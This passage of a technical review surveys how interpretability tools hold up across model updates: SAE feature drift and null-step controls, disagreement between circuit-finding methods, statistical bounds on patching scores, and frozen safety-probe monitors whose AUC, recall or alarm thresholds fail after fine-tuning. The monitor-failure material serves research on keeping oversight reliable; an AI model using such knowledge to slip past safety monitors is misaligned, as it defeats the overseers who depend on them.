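Researchers who follow features through fine-tuning often avoid fresh seeds. They train a dictionary on the base model and then continue training it on each new checkpoint, which is called warm-starting. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers don't need to match features between checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses the gradual change in activations between checkpoints to reduce the compute and noise in this kind of analysis.

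Warm-starting reduces the noise but does not remove it. Between one checkpoint and the next, the model has changed, but the dictionary has also had more training, and that moves its features too. The null-step control measures the second effect separately. It comes from an anonymous paper under double-blind review, *Retraining Is the Confound*, whose data and weights are public as *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*. The procedure is:

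1. Train a dictionary on activations from the base model.
2. Continue training it on activations from the first fine-tuned checkpoint, and measure how far each feature's direction moves.
3. Return to the original dictionary and continue training it by the identical recipe, but on activations from the frozen base model.
4. Measure how far the features move this time, and compare the two movements.

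The model is the same in the third step, so any movement there must come from retraining. Suppose the average cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions is 0.90 after the real step and 0.92 after the null step. If we measure movement as one minus the cosine similarity, the average movement is 0.10 in the real step and 0.08 in the null step, so retraining alone produces 80% as much movement as the real step.

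The real step turned the feature by about 26° and the null step by about 23°, but subtracting these angles can misjudge how far the model's change turned the feature. For unit vectors, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, and squared distances add up when two movements are at right angles. If the model's change moved the feature at right angles to the retraining movement, it contributed $0.10 - 0.08 = 0.02$, which corresponds to about 11° rather than 3°. It also helps to repeat both steps with several seeds and compare the directions of movement, since a real change in the model should move a feature in a similar direction each time.

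The public files contain 112 dictionaries from five fine-tuning runs at four layers, including one run with shuffled reward labels. Each layer has around a dozen null steps, and there are also null chains of seven successive steps. Because movement from retraining can accumulate, a fair comparison is between the seventh fine-tuned checkpoint and the seventh null step.

Features that never become active need separate treatment because they receive little or no training signal and hardly move, which lowers the average. If a fifth of the features are frozen in this way and the average movement is 0.08, the others have moved by 0.10 on average. When the real and null dictionaries contain different numbers of frozen features, their raw averages are not comparable. The artifact page gives a "raw share" of 95.1% for a JumpReLU dictionary at layer 18, and 91.3% after correcting for frozen features,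 but doesn't define "share". It may mean the part of the movement that retraining explains, but without a definition the figures don't support that claim. The replications repeat only the dictionary training, because every fine-tuned chain uses the same sequence of checkpoints.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers published a method in the Transformer Circuits Thread for separating the effects of changing the data from those of changing the model. They retrained a dictionary either on the new fine-tuning data or on the fine-tuned model, and compared how its features changed. A null step adds the case in which neither the data nor the model changes.

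*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* shows that the result of a no-change control depends on how "no change" is defined. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on two models' activations, and researchers use it to find features that belong to only one of them. None of 12 crosscoders produced such features when both sides received identical activations from the base model. When the two sides received the base model's activations on different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison between the base model and its fine-tuned version. If a study feeds both models the same text, its control should therefore also use the same text on both sides.

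### Two methods, two circuits

Circuit results depend heavily on how researchers search for the circuit. Patching each component of a large model separately is slow, so researchers often use approximations that score all components at once. Li and Subramani (2026) compared two of these approximations across six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by the output's average sensitivity to that component, taken over several points between the prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the sensitivity with a score that it passes backwards from layer to layer.

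For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the top-scoring 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLPs). They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same model and task had an average index of only 0.23.

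If the circuits are the same size, an index of 0.23 means that they share about 37% of their components. Two random circuits, each containing a tenth of the model's components, would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. But changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, since the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

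The methods tend to select different kinds of components. In the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLPs (93.5% and 98.5%), and EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers than RelP did. For circuits made of individual neurons, the index was 0.16. This is lower, but random overlap would be close to zero because these circuits contain a much smaller fraction of the model.

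Repeating one method on more examples would not have revealed the problem. EAP-IG was quite consistent across examples, and a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's overall circuit. Yet removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of what EAP-IG consistently finds seems to be components the model needs whatever the task.

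Anyone comparing circuits from two checkpoints should therefore use the same method and settings on both. If one team finds a circuit in the base model with EAP-IG and another finds one in the fine-tuned model with RelP, we would expect an overlap of about 0.23 even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

### Variation from the choice of prompts

Even a fixed method gives different circuits when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They used exact patching to calculate the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A connection's effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt, and fast approximations of patching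 added further noise.

To see how this affects the final circuit, they used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing the same prompt to appear more than once, and repeated the whole search on each. To see why the circuits differ, suppose a connection has a large effect on one of four prompts and none on the other three. A bootstrap sample of four prompts omits that one prompt with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, and the connection then drops out of the circuit.

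Méloux and colleagues separately examined sensitivity to the researcher's choices, such as the wording of prompts, the strength of the corruption, and the rule for combining scores. They found unstable circuits across nearly all of the changes they tested. When they varied several choices at once for GPT-2 small on a task about completing a range of years, no method consistently produced similar circuits.

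The bootstrap estimates how much a circuit's membership and performance would vary with another sample of similar prompts. It does not guarantee a limit on either, and it cannot reveal a bias that affects every sample in the same way, such as EAP-IG's tendency to favor MLPs. Researchers have to vary the method to find such a bias.

### Bounds on a patching score

A different question is how accurately an experiment has measured one particular circuit's score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives guaranteed bounds for this. The researcher first states a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over everything that could be drawn:

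$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal D\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

For patching, $Y$ can be the fraction of the original behaviour that returns when the researcher restores a component's activation, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Stating $\Pi$ is important because a circuit may do well when an intervention swaps a tenth of its parts and badly when it swaps half, so claims about the two cases are different claims.

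If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 with 1,000 tests and 0.096 with 200. Reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 18,000 tests.

This bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee also gives confidence sequences, which are valid at every point during the experiment. The simplest one spreads the permitted 5% error over all possible stopping times, and its margin after 1,000 tests is 0.095, more than twice that of the earlier bound. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

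Researchers may also want to oversample interventions that seem likely to break the circuit. A plain average would then make the circuit look worse than it is under $\Pi$. Asiaee corrects this by giving the oversampled interventions less weight. If at least half of the draws still come from $\Pi$, no result gets a weight above 2, so a single rare case cannot dominate the average.

The bound applies only to the score as defined, so a margin calculated for one way of combining prompts is not valid for another. For example, if the original behaviour measures 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and a patch restores all of the first and none of the second, averaging the two restored fractions gives 0.5. The usual faithfulness formula divides the total restored by the total available, which gives 0.8. A narrow margin also does not imply that a new search would find the same circuit, or that no other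 circuit scores as high.

Asiaee studied circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Apparent differences between two checkpoints can also lack support. If a circuit scores 0.90 on the old checkpoint and 0.86 on the new one, with 1,000 tests each, both scores have a margin of 0.043, so their ranges overlap and the drop could be due to sampling. Researchers can detect a smaller change by running the same prompts and interventions on both checkpoints and analysing the difference for each test, provided that the scores tend to rise and fall together and the interval accounts for their variation.

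## Probes after a model update

Simple probes hardly vary between runs on the same weights, whereas dictionaries and circuits can vary a lot. A researcher can therefore freeze a probe, run the same test prompts through the old and new models, and attribute most of any change in the probe's score to the update. Duan did this for two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and twelve kinds of update.

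### The benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on each original model for four tasks, called monitors. Each probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt.

| Monitor | What the probe has to detect |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection labelled for harm |
| Privacy | Text that contains personal information |
| Refusal | Unsafe prompts in XSTest, whose safe prompts use similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" |
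| High stakes | High-stakes versions of synthetic prompts on matched topics |

The refusal monitor's name is slightly misleading. Its labels say whether a prompt is unsafe, so it does not test whether the model refuses.

Five of the updates were quantization methods. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Duan trained one adapter for following general instructions, one for safety and one for removing personal information, and tested each as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

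For each monitor, Duan used six layers and trained five probes per layer on different samples of the training data. Every combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample is a cell, which gives $2 \times 4 \times 12 \times 6 \times 5 = 2{,}880$ cells. Three of the quantization methods were unavailable for Gemma, leaving 2,520. The main measure is the change in the frozen probe's AUC on the same test prompts:

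$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{before}}$$

Duan set the criteria before the full run. A cell counts only if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update, and every completed cell met this requirement. A drop of 0.05 or more is large, and a probe with a final AUC below 0.70 is no longer usable.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

| Update | Large drops | Final AUC below 0.70 | Median change in AUC | Cells |
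|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with INT8 or NF4 | 1.5% | none | −0.002 | 480 |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 3.3% | none | −0.006 | 240 |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 0.8% | none | −0.006 | 120 |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 43.3% | 13.8% | −0.037 | 720 |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% | −0.038 | 720 |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% | −0.057 | 240 |

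The gap between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on Duan's exact cutoff for a large drop. At any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantized cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% for every type of LoRA update. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to preserve the model's outputs and usually leave the relevant activations nearly unchanged as well (though they can still damage sparse autoencoder features).

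Separate and merged adapters harmed almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how the adapter is served. The table's QLoRA row contains only safety adapters, while the LoRA rows average over all three kinds, so QLoRA's worse result may not be due to QLoRA itself.

The percentages are also less certain than the large number of cells suggests. All 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters, three per model. Duan's 95% interval for the share of large drops, about 40% to 47%, assumes the cells are independent, so it understates how much that share might differ with another adapter. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, more than half the typical AUC loss from LoRA.

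### Which monitors fail

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Same at 5% | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% |

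These figures pool all the updates, but a third of the cells are quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. The privacy monitor had 360 large drops across all its cells, 420 of which were fine-tuned, so between 82% and 86% of its fine-tuned cells had a large drop. Duan suspects that details such as a phone number lie along minor directions in the activations, which fine-tuning easily disturbs. One of the three adapters also directly trained the model to handle personal information differently.

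The high-stakes probes' median AUC fell by only 0.014, but their recall (the share of positive prompts caught) at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points, the largest drop of the four. An operator who checked only the AUC would have missed the drop in recall. The recall figures are noisy, though, because the test sets had at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate allows at most one false alarm.

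### The information survives and its direction moves

A frozen probe could fail because the updated model no longer represents the property, or because it represents it in a different direction. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update lowered a frozen probe's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe that recovered 98.1% of the loss would reach 0.948.

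A simplified model shows how a change of direction lowers the score. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two Gaussian clouds, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance $d$ apart. The best probe points from one centre to the other. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt 2$, so

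$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $d = 2.33$, the AUC is 0.95.

Now let an update turn the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$, leaving the distance and the noise unchanged. Along the frozen probe's direction, the centres are now only $d\cos\theta$ apart:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

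| Rotation | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30° | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The model separates the classes equally well at every angle. By Duan's criteria, the frozen probe has a large drop in performance at angles of about 39° or more and is unusable at about 71° or more.

Rotations in real models can be large enough to matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for whether a model recognises it is being tested. Between the base and post-trained versions of Olmo, an open model family, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (an angle of about 44°) at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 (about 34°) at 32 billion. Between later stages of post-training, the similarity was at least 0.998 (less than 4°).

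But the angle alone does not determine how much performance a probe loses. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

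This can happen when an update adds separation in a new direction and leaves the old separation in place. In the simplified model, suppose the difference between the centres changes from (2.33, 0) to (2.33, 1.35). Its direction turns by 30°, but the frozen probe uses only the first coordinate and keeps its AUC of 0.95. A retrained probe would reach 0.97. This fits a result in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), where newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

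Real noise is also unequal across directions. If it were equal, the angles Tsatsos measured for the reasoning models would leave a frozen probe with 82% to 86% of the new model's class separation. The measured share was 88% to 98%. The cosine formula therefore helps explain how a probe can fail, but it is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

Nor does retraining always restore the full score, as in the study of reinforcement learning on a coding task described earlier.

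### Repair without labels

If the information has only moved, a researcher may be able to move it back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and used the paired activations to fit a map $A$ for each model, update and layer, so that

$$A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) \approx h_{\text{old}}(x)$$

The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation $A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$ instead of $h_{\text{new}}(x)$. If the update had only rotated every activation by a matrix $Q$, the ideal $A$ would be the reverse rotation, $Q^T$. Fitting $A$ doesn't require knowing which prompts are harmful, but it does require the old checkpoint or its saved activations for those prompts.

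Duan tried the repair on a separate grid of 216 cells. The map repaired all 111 cells that needed it; the other 105 did not. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, because a probe that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 meets it before any repair. The AUCs are more convincing than the number of successful repairs. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best maps restored them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes also returned to their original AUC.

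### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC before anyone tests the updated model. Their inputs were the type of update, the monitor and layer, the probe's original performance, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' centres. Duan compared these models with a lookup table that predicts the average change for similar cells.

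Duan measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings of the cells agree perfectly. For a family of updates left out of training, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For a model left out of training, it was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the table. This is little evidence that the prediction carries over to new models, and two models are too few to test this properly.

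The ranking is most useful to a team with too many probes to test them all. A team that could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by testing the riskiest first than by using the simpler methods Duan compared. A team with a single probe and a few hundred labelled prompts would do better to test the probe directly.

### When the AUC holds and the threshold fails

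A deployed monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, and a model update can make that threshold wrong without changing the AUC. In the simplified model, suppose harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average 2.33, and the threshold is 2.33. The monitor then flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches half of the harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUC is unchanged, but the monitor flags 9% of harmless prompts and catches 84% of harmful ones. If the update instead subtracts 1, the monitor catches only 16% of harmful prompts.

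Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 public model updates, two of them with two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model. After the update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases. When Mistral-7B v0.1 went from base to instruct, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. That was the largest AUC change in any of the cases, so all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

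In one other case, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A drop in this share is the more dangerous failure for a safety monitor.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine cells, most of which compared a base model with its instruct version. Shire and Kim gave those instruct models prompts without the chat template normally used with them, so part of the shift may come from the format. In the second group, where instruct models received their templates, the rate doubled in two cells. It doubled in neither when the researchers used the activation at the last position of the template and chose the layer again.

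Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cells of the first group. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the monitor detected 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

Shire and Kim also tested Duan's kind of repair. Duan gives no method for fitting $A$, so they tried two, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries) and a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Both kept the AUC high. But with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three groups of updates. With the restricted map, it missed by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases, respectively. The threshold therefore still needs to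 be checked after a map repairs the ranking.

### Probes built on distances to fixed examples

Another approach is to design the probe so that updates affect it less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. They join a prompt's activations from several layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and compute

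$$R(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\big], \qquad \angle(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The probe receives these $k$ angles instead of the activations. Bakker and Louizos trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the average drop in AUC, in hundredths.

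| Model and update | Standard probe | Anchors, six layers joined | Anchors, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 quantization | 3.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 quantization | 0.2 | none | 0.4 |

Joining the layers seems to contribute more to the improvement than using anchors, because single-layer anchored probes did worse than standard ones on the fine-tuned 7B model. The probes in the table used the anchors' activations from before the update, so the improvement did not come from angles staying stable as the update moved the anchors and prompts together. Recomputing these activations on the updated model did not make the six-layer probes reliably better.

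The losses of standard probes are hard to reconcile with Duan's results. XSTest was Duan's most stable monitor, with a median loss of 0.005, but here it lost 0.05 to 0.10 after fine-tuning. Duan's figure is a median that includes quantized models, which explains some of the gap. The two studies also share only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, although Bakker and Louizos write that Duan used the 3B model too. Shire and Kim found a median loss of only about 0.009 across nine LoRA updates of Mistral-7B, and could not identify why their result differed from those of the other two studies.

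All three papers report that fine-tuning can make a probe stale, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much a new update will lower its AUC. The papers are preprints and cover only a few monitoring tasks, and their update tests use models with at most 9 billion parameters. A company with a much larger model has little basis for assuming the same failure rates.

An operator can also use anchored probes after replacing the model with one from another family. A standard probe is useless for this, even if the two models have the same dimensions. Bakker and Louizos found that standard trivia probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance. An anchored probe for unsafe answers had an average AUC of 0.949 on the model it was trained on and 0.864 on other models in the same pool.

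On the same task, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, which were both outside the pool, though these estimates are noisy because few of the models' answers were unsafe. Transfer also failed when predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be correct, a task with more balanced data. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model's own activations.

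## Sparse autoencoder features after fine-tuning and compression

Updating a model can also make a sparse autoencoder fit it less well, but two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how much. In a forum post, Kissane and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on base models also worked well on the chat models derived from them. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, found that most features disappeared when they fine-tuned a small model.

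Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on simple stories, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder dictionary for each model. They counted a base-model feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Only 959 features, about 6% of the base model's dictionary, persisted into either fine-tuned model. A feature for assigning values to variables persisted in both. A feature for Python's error handling did not persist in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of 0.41.

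The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kissane and colleagues tested whether an old dictionary could reconstruct new activations, and Horn and Elliott tested whether a new dictionary had a feature that was active on the same tokens. Some of the features that Horn and Elliott could not match would also have lacked a match in a dictionary trained with a new random seed, although they note that their matches were worse than those between two similar models trained on identical data.

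Three questions about an old dictionary need separate answers:

| Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Can it still reconstruct the new model's activations? | Share of the variance left unexplained |
| Is each feature still active on the same inputs? | Correlation of its activations before and after, or overlap between the sets of active features |
| Does adding or removing a feature still have the same effect? | Change in the model's output or behaviour |

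The unexplained variance is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used general web text to train dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Running chat text through the base models raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat models added another 2% to 3%, so the change of text did more harm than fine-tuning. Neither change made much difference in the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's original training data.

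Kissane and colleagues had attributed the good transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through each base model and its chat version and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the dictionary's error on the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations, so the dictionary was capturing something specific to the chat model.

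It did so with different features. The overlap between the two models' active features (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each dictionary keeps 100 features per token, so 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

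The overlaps make the change look larger than it is, because they describe only the tokens on which the activations differed most. Ladner and Althoff also found an overlap in the same range at GPT-2's worst layer after only replacing a word with a synonym.

The case study on refusal is more informative because it includes interventions. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers listed the 64 features of the base dictionary whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers then combined the feature directions on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and added or removed each approximation in the chat model.

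| | Features chosen on the chat model | Features chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the combination accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). Removing the combination still suppressed refusals about as well as removing the true direction.

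The base dictionary therefore contained directions that control refusal in the chat model, but selecting features by their activity in the base model would have missed nearly all of them. The prompt format may explain part of the difference between the lists, because the chat model received its template and the base model received a plainer layout. The experiment also did not test whether these features had a similar effect before fine-tuning, because it intervened only on the chat model.

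### Similar activations, different features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used a frozen dictionary to follow Gemma-3-1B-it, which was already instruction-tuned, through further training. Chopra trained separate copies on logical inference, maths problems and refusing harmful requests, with 2,000 examples each, and on calling software tools, with 50. The table gives the cosine similarity between each trained copy and the original model on held-out text, for both the activations and the features of a 262,144-feature dictionary.

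| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

More than half of the drop to 0.557 had already happened after 400 examples.

High cosine similarity between raw activations is poor evidence that features have stayed the same. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, because both vectors share a large first entry. But a dictionary can absorb that entry into its constant term, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and use one feature for each of the other two entries. The feature values then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

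Retraining noise cannot explain Chopra's result, because a frozen dictionary applied to an unchanged model would give exactly 1. But an arbitrary change to the activations might also push many features across their thresholds. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show whether fine-tuning alters particular concepts or just pushes features across their thresholds as any change of that size would.

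### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model. They also measured perplexity (lower is better), the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as unsure as it is about the next token.

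| Version | Perplexity | Unexplained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Magnitude, 30% of weights removed | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on Wanda-pruned models with up to 50% of the weights removed. For Gemma 3 1B, this is true only of reconstruction, because the dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance in the activations of a model that could barely predict text. With 30% of the weights removed, the dictionary reconstructed the Wanda-pruned model's activations better than the magnitude-pruned model's, although the Wanda-pruned model predicted text much worse.

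One likely reason is that a few very large coordinates account for most of the variance in this model's activations, so a dictionary can score well by reconstructing those accurately. When Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on activations with every coordinate rescaled to the same variance, 37% of the variance remained unexplained even without pruning. On Gemma 2 2B, Google's dictionary left 26.7% unexplained before pruning. Removing half the weights raised this to 37.3% with Wanda and 53.3% with magnitude pruning.

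Retraining a dictionary on a pruned model may not improve it much. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and found that the original dictionaries performed about as well as new ones. But they evaluated each dictionary as a whole, so we can't tell from their results whether a particular feature kept its meaning.

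Borobia and colleagues studied individual features by training new dictionaries on the pruned models. After 30% Wanda pruning of Gemma 3, 67% of the original features had a close match in the new dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, and the researchers take this gap as proof that the survival figures reflect pruning rather than training noise. However, they used the same seed for the original and new dictionaries. This presumably gave both the same starting weights, which may account for much of the 67%.

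The same doubt affects their most surprising result, that rarely active features survive best. After 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the features in the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% in the most frequent fifth. A rarely active feature gets little training, so its two copies could match because neither moved far from its starting point.

The study also measured the effect of removing features. In Gemma 3, removing one of the 100 best-matched features changed the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.695 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0), and removing one of the 100 worst-matched changed them by 0.696. The researchers infer that survival does not predict a feature's importance, but the test may not support this. Their method replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus one feature. If they compared the result with the untouched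 model, as their description suggests, most of the change could be reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature they remove. Comparing reconstructions with and without the feature would isolate its effect.

### Quantization

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoided the problem of new dictionaries by keeping one fixed. The study used round-to-nearest quantization, the simplest method, which sets a step size for each output channel from its largest weight and rounds every weight in the channel to the nearest multiple of that step. For example, if the largest weight is 0.62, 6-bit rounding has steps of 0.02, so a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.005 and the same weight becomes roughly 0.015.

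Duan ran the same tokens through the original and rounded models and correlated each feature's activations between the two. Features were classed as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The figures for Gemma-2-2B cover only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
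|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
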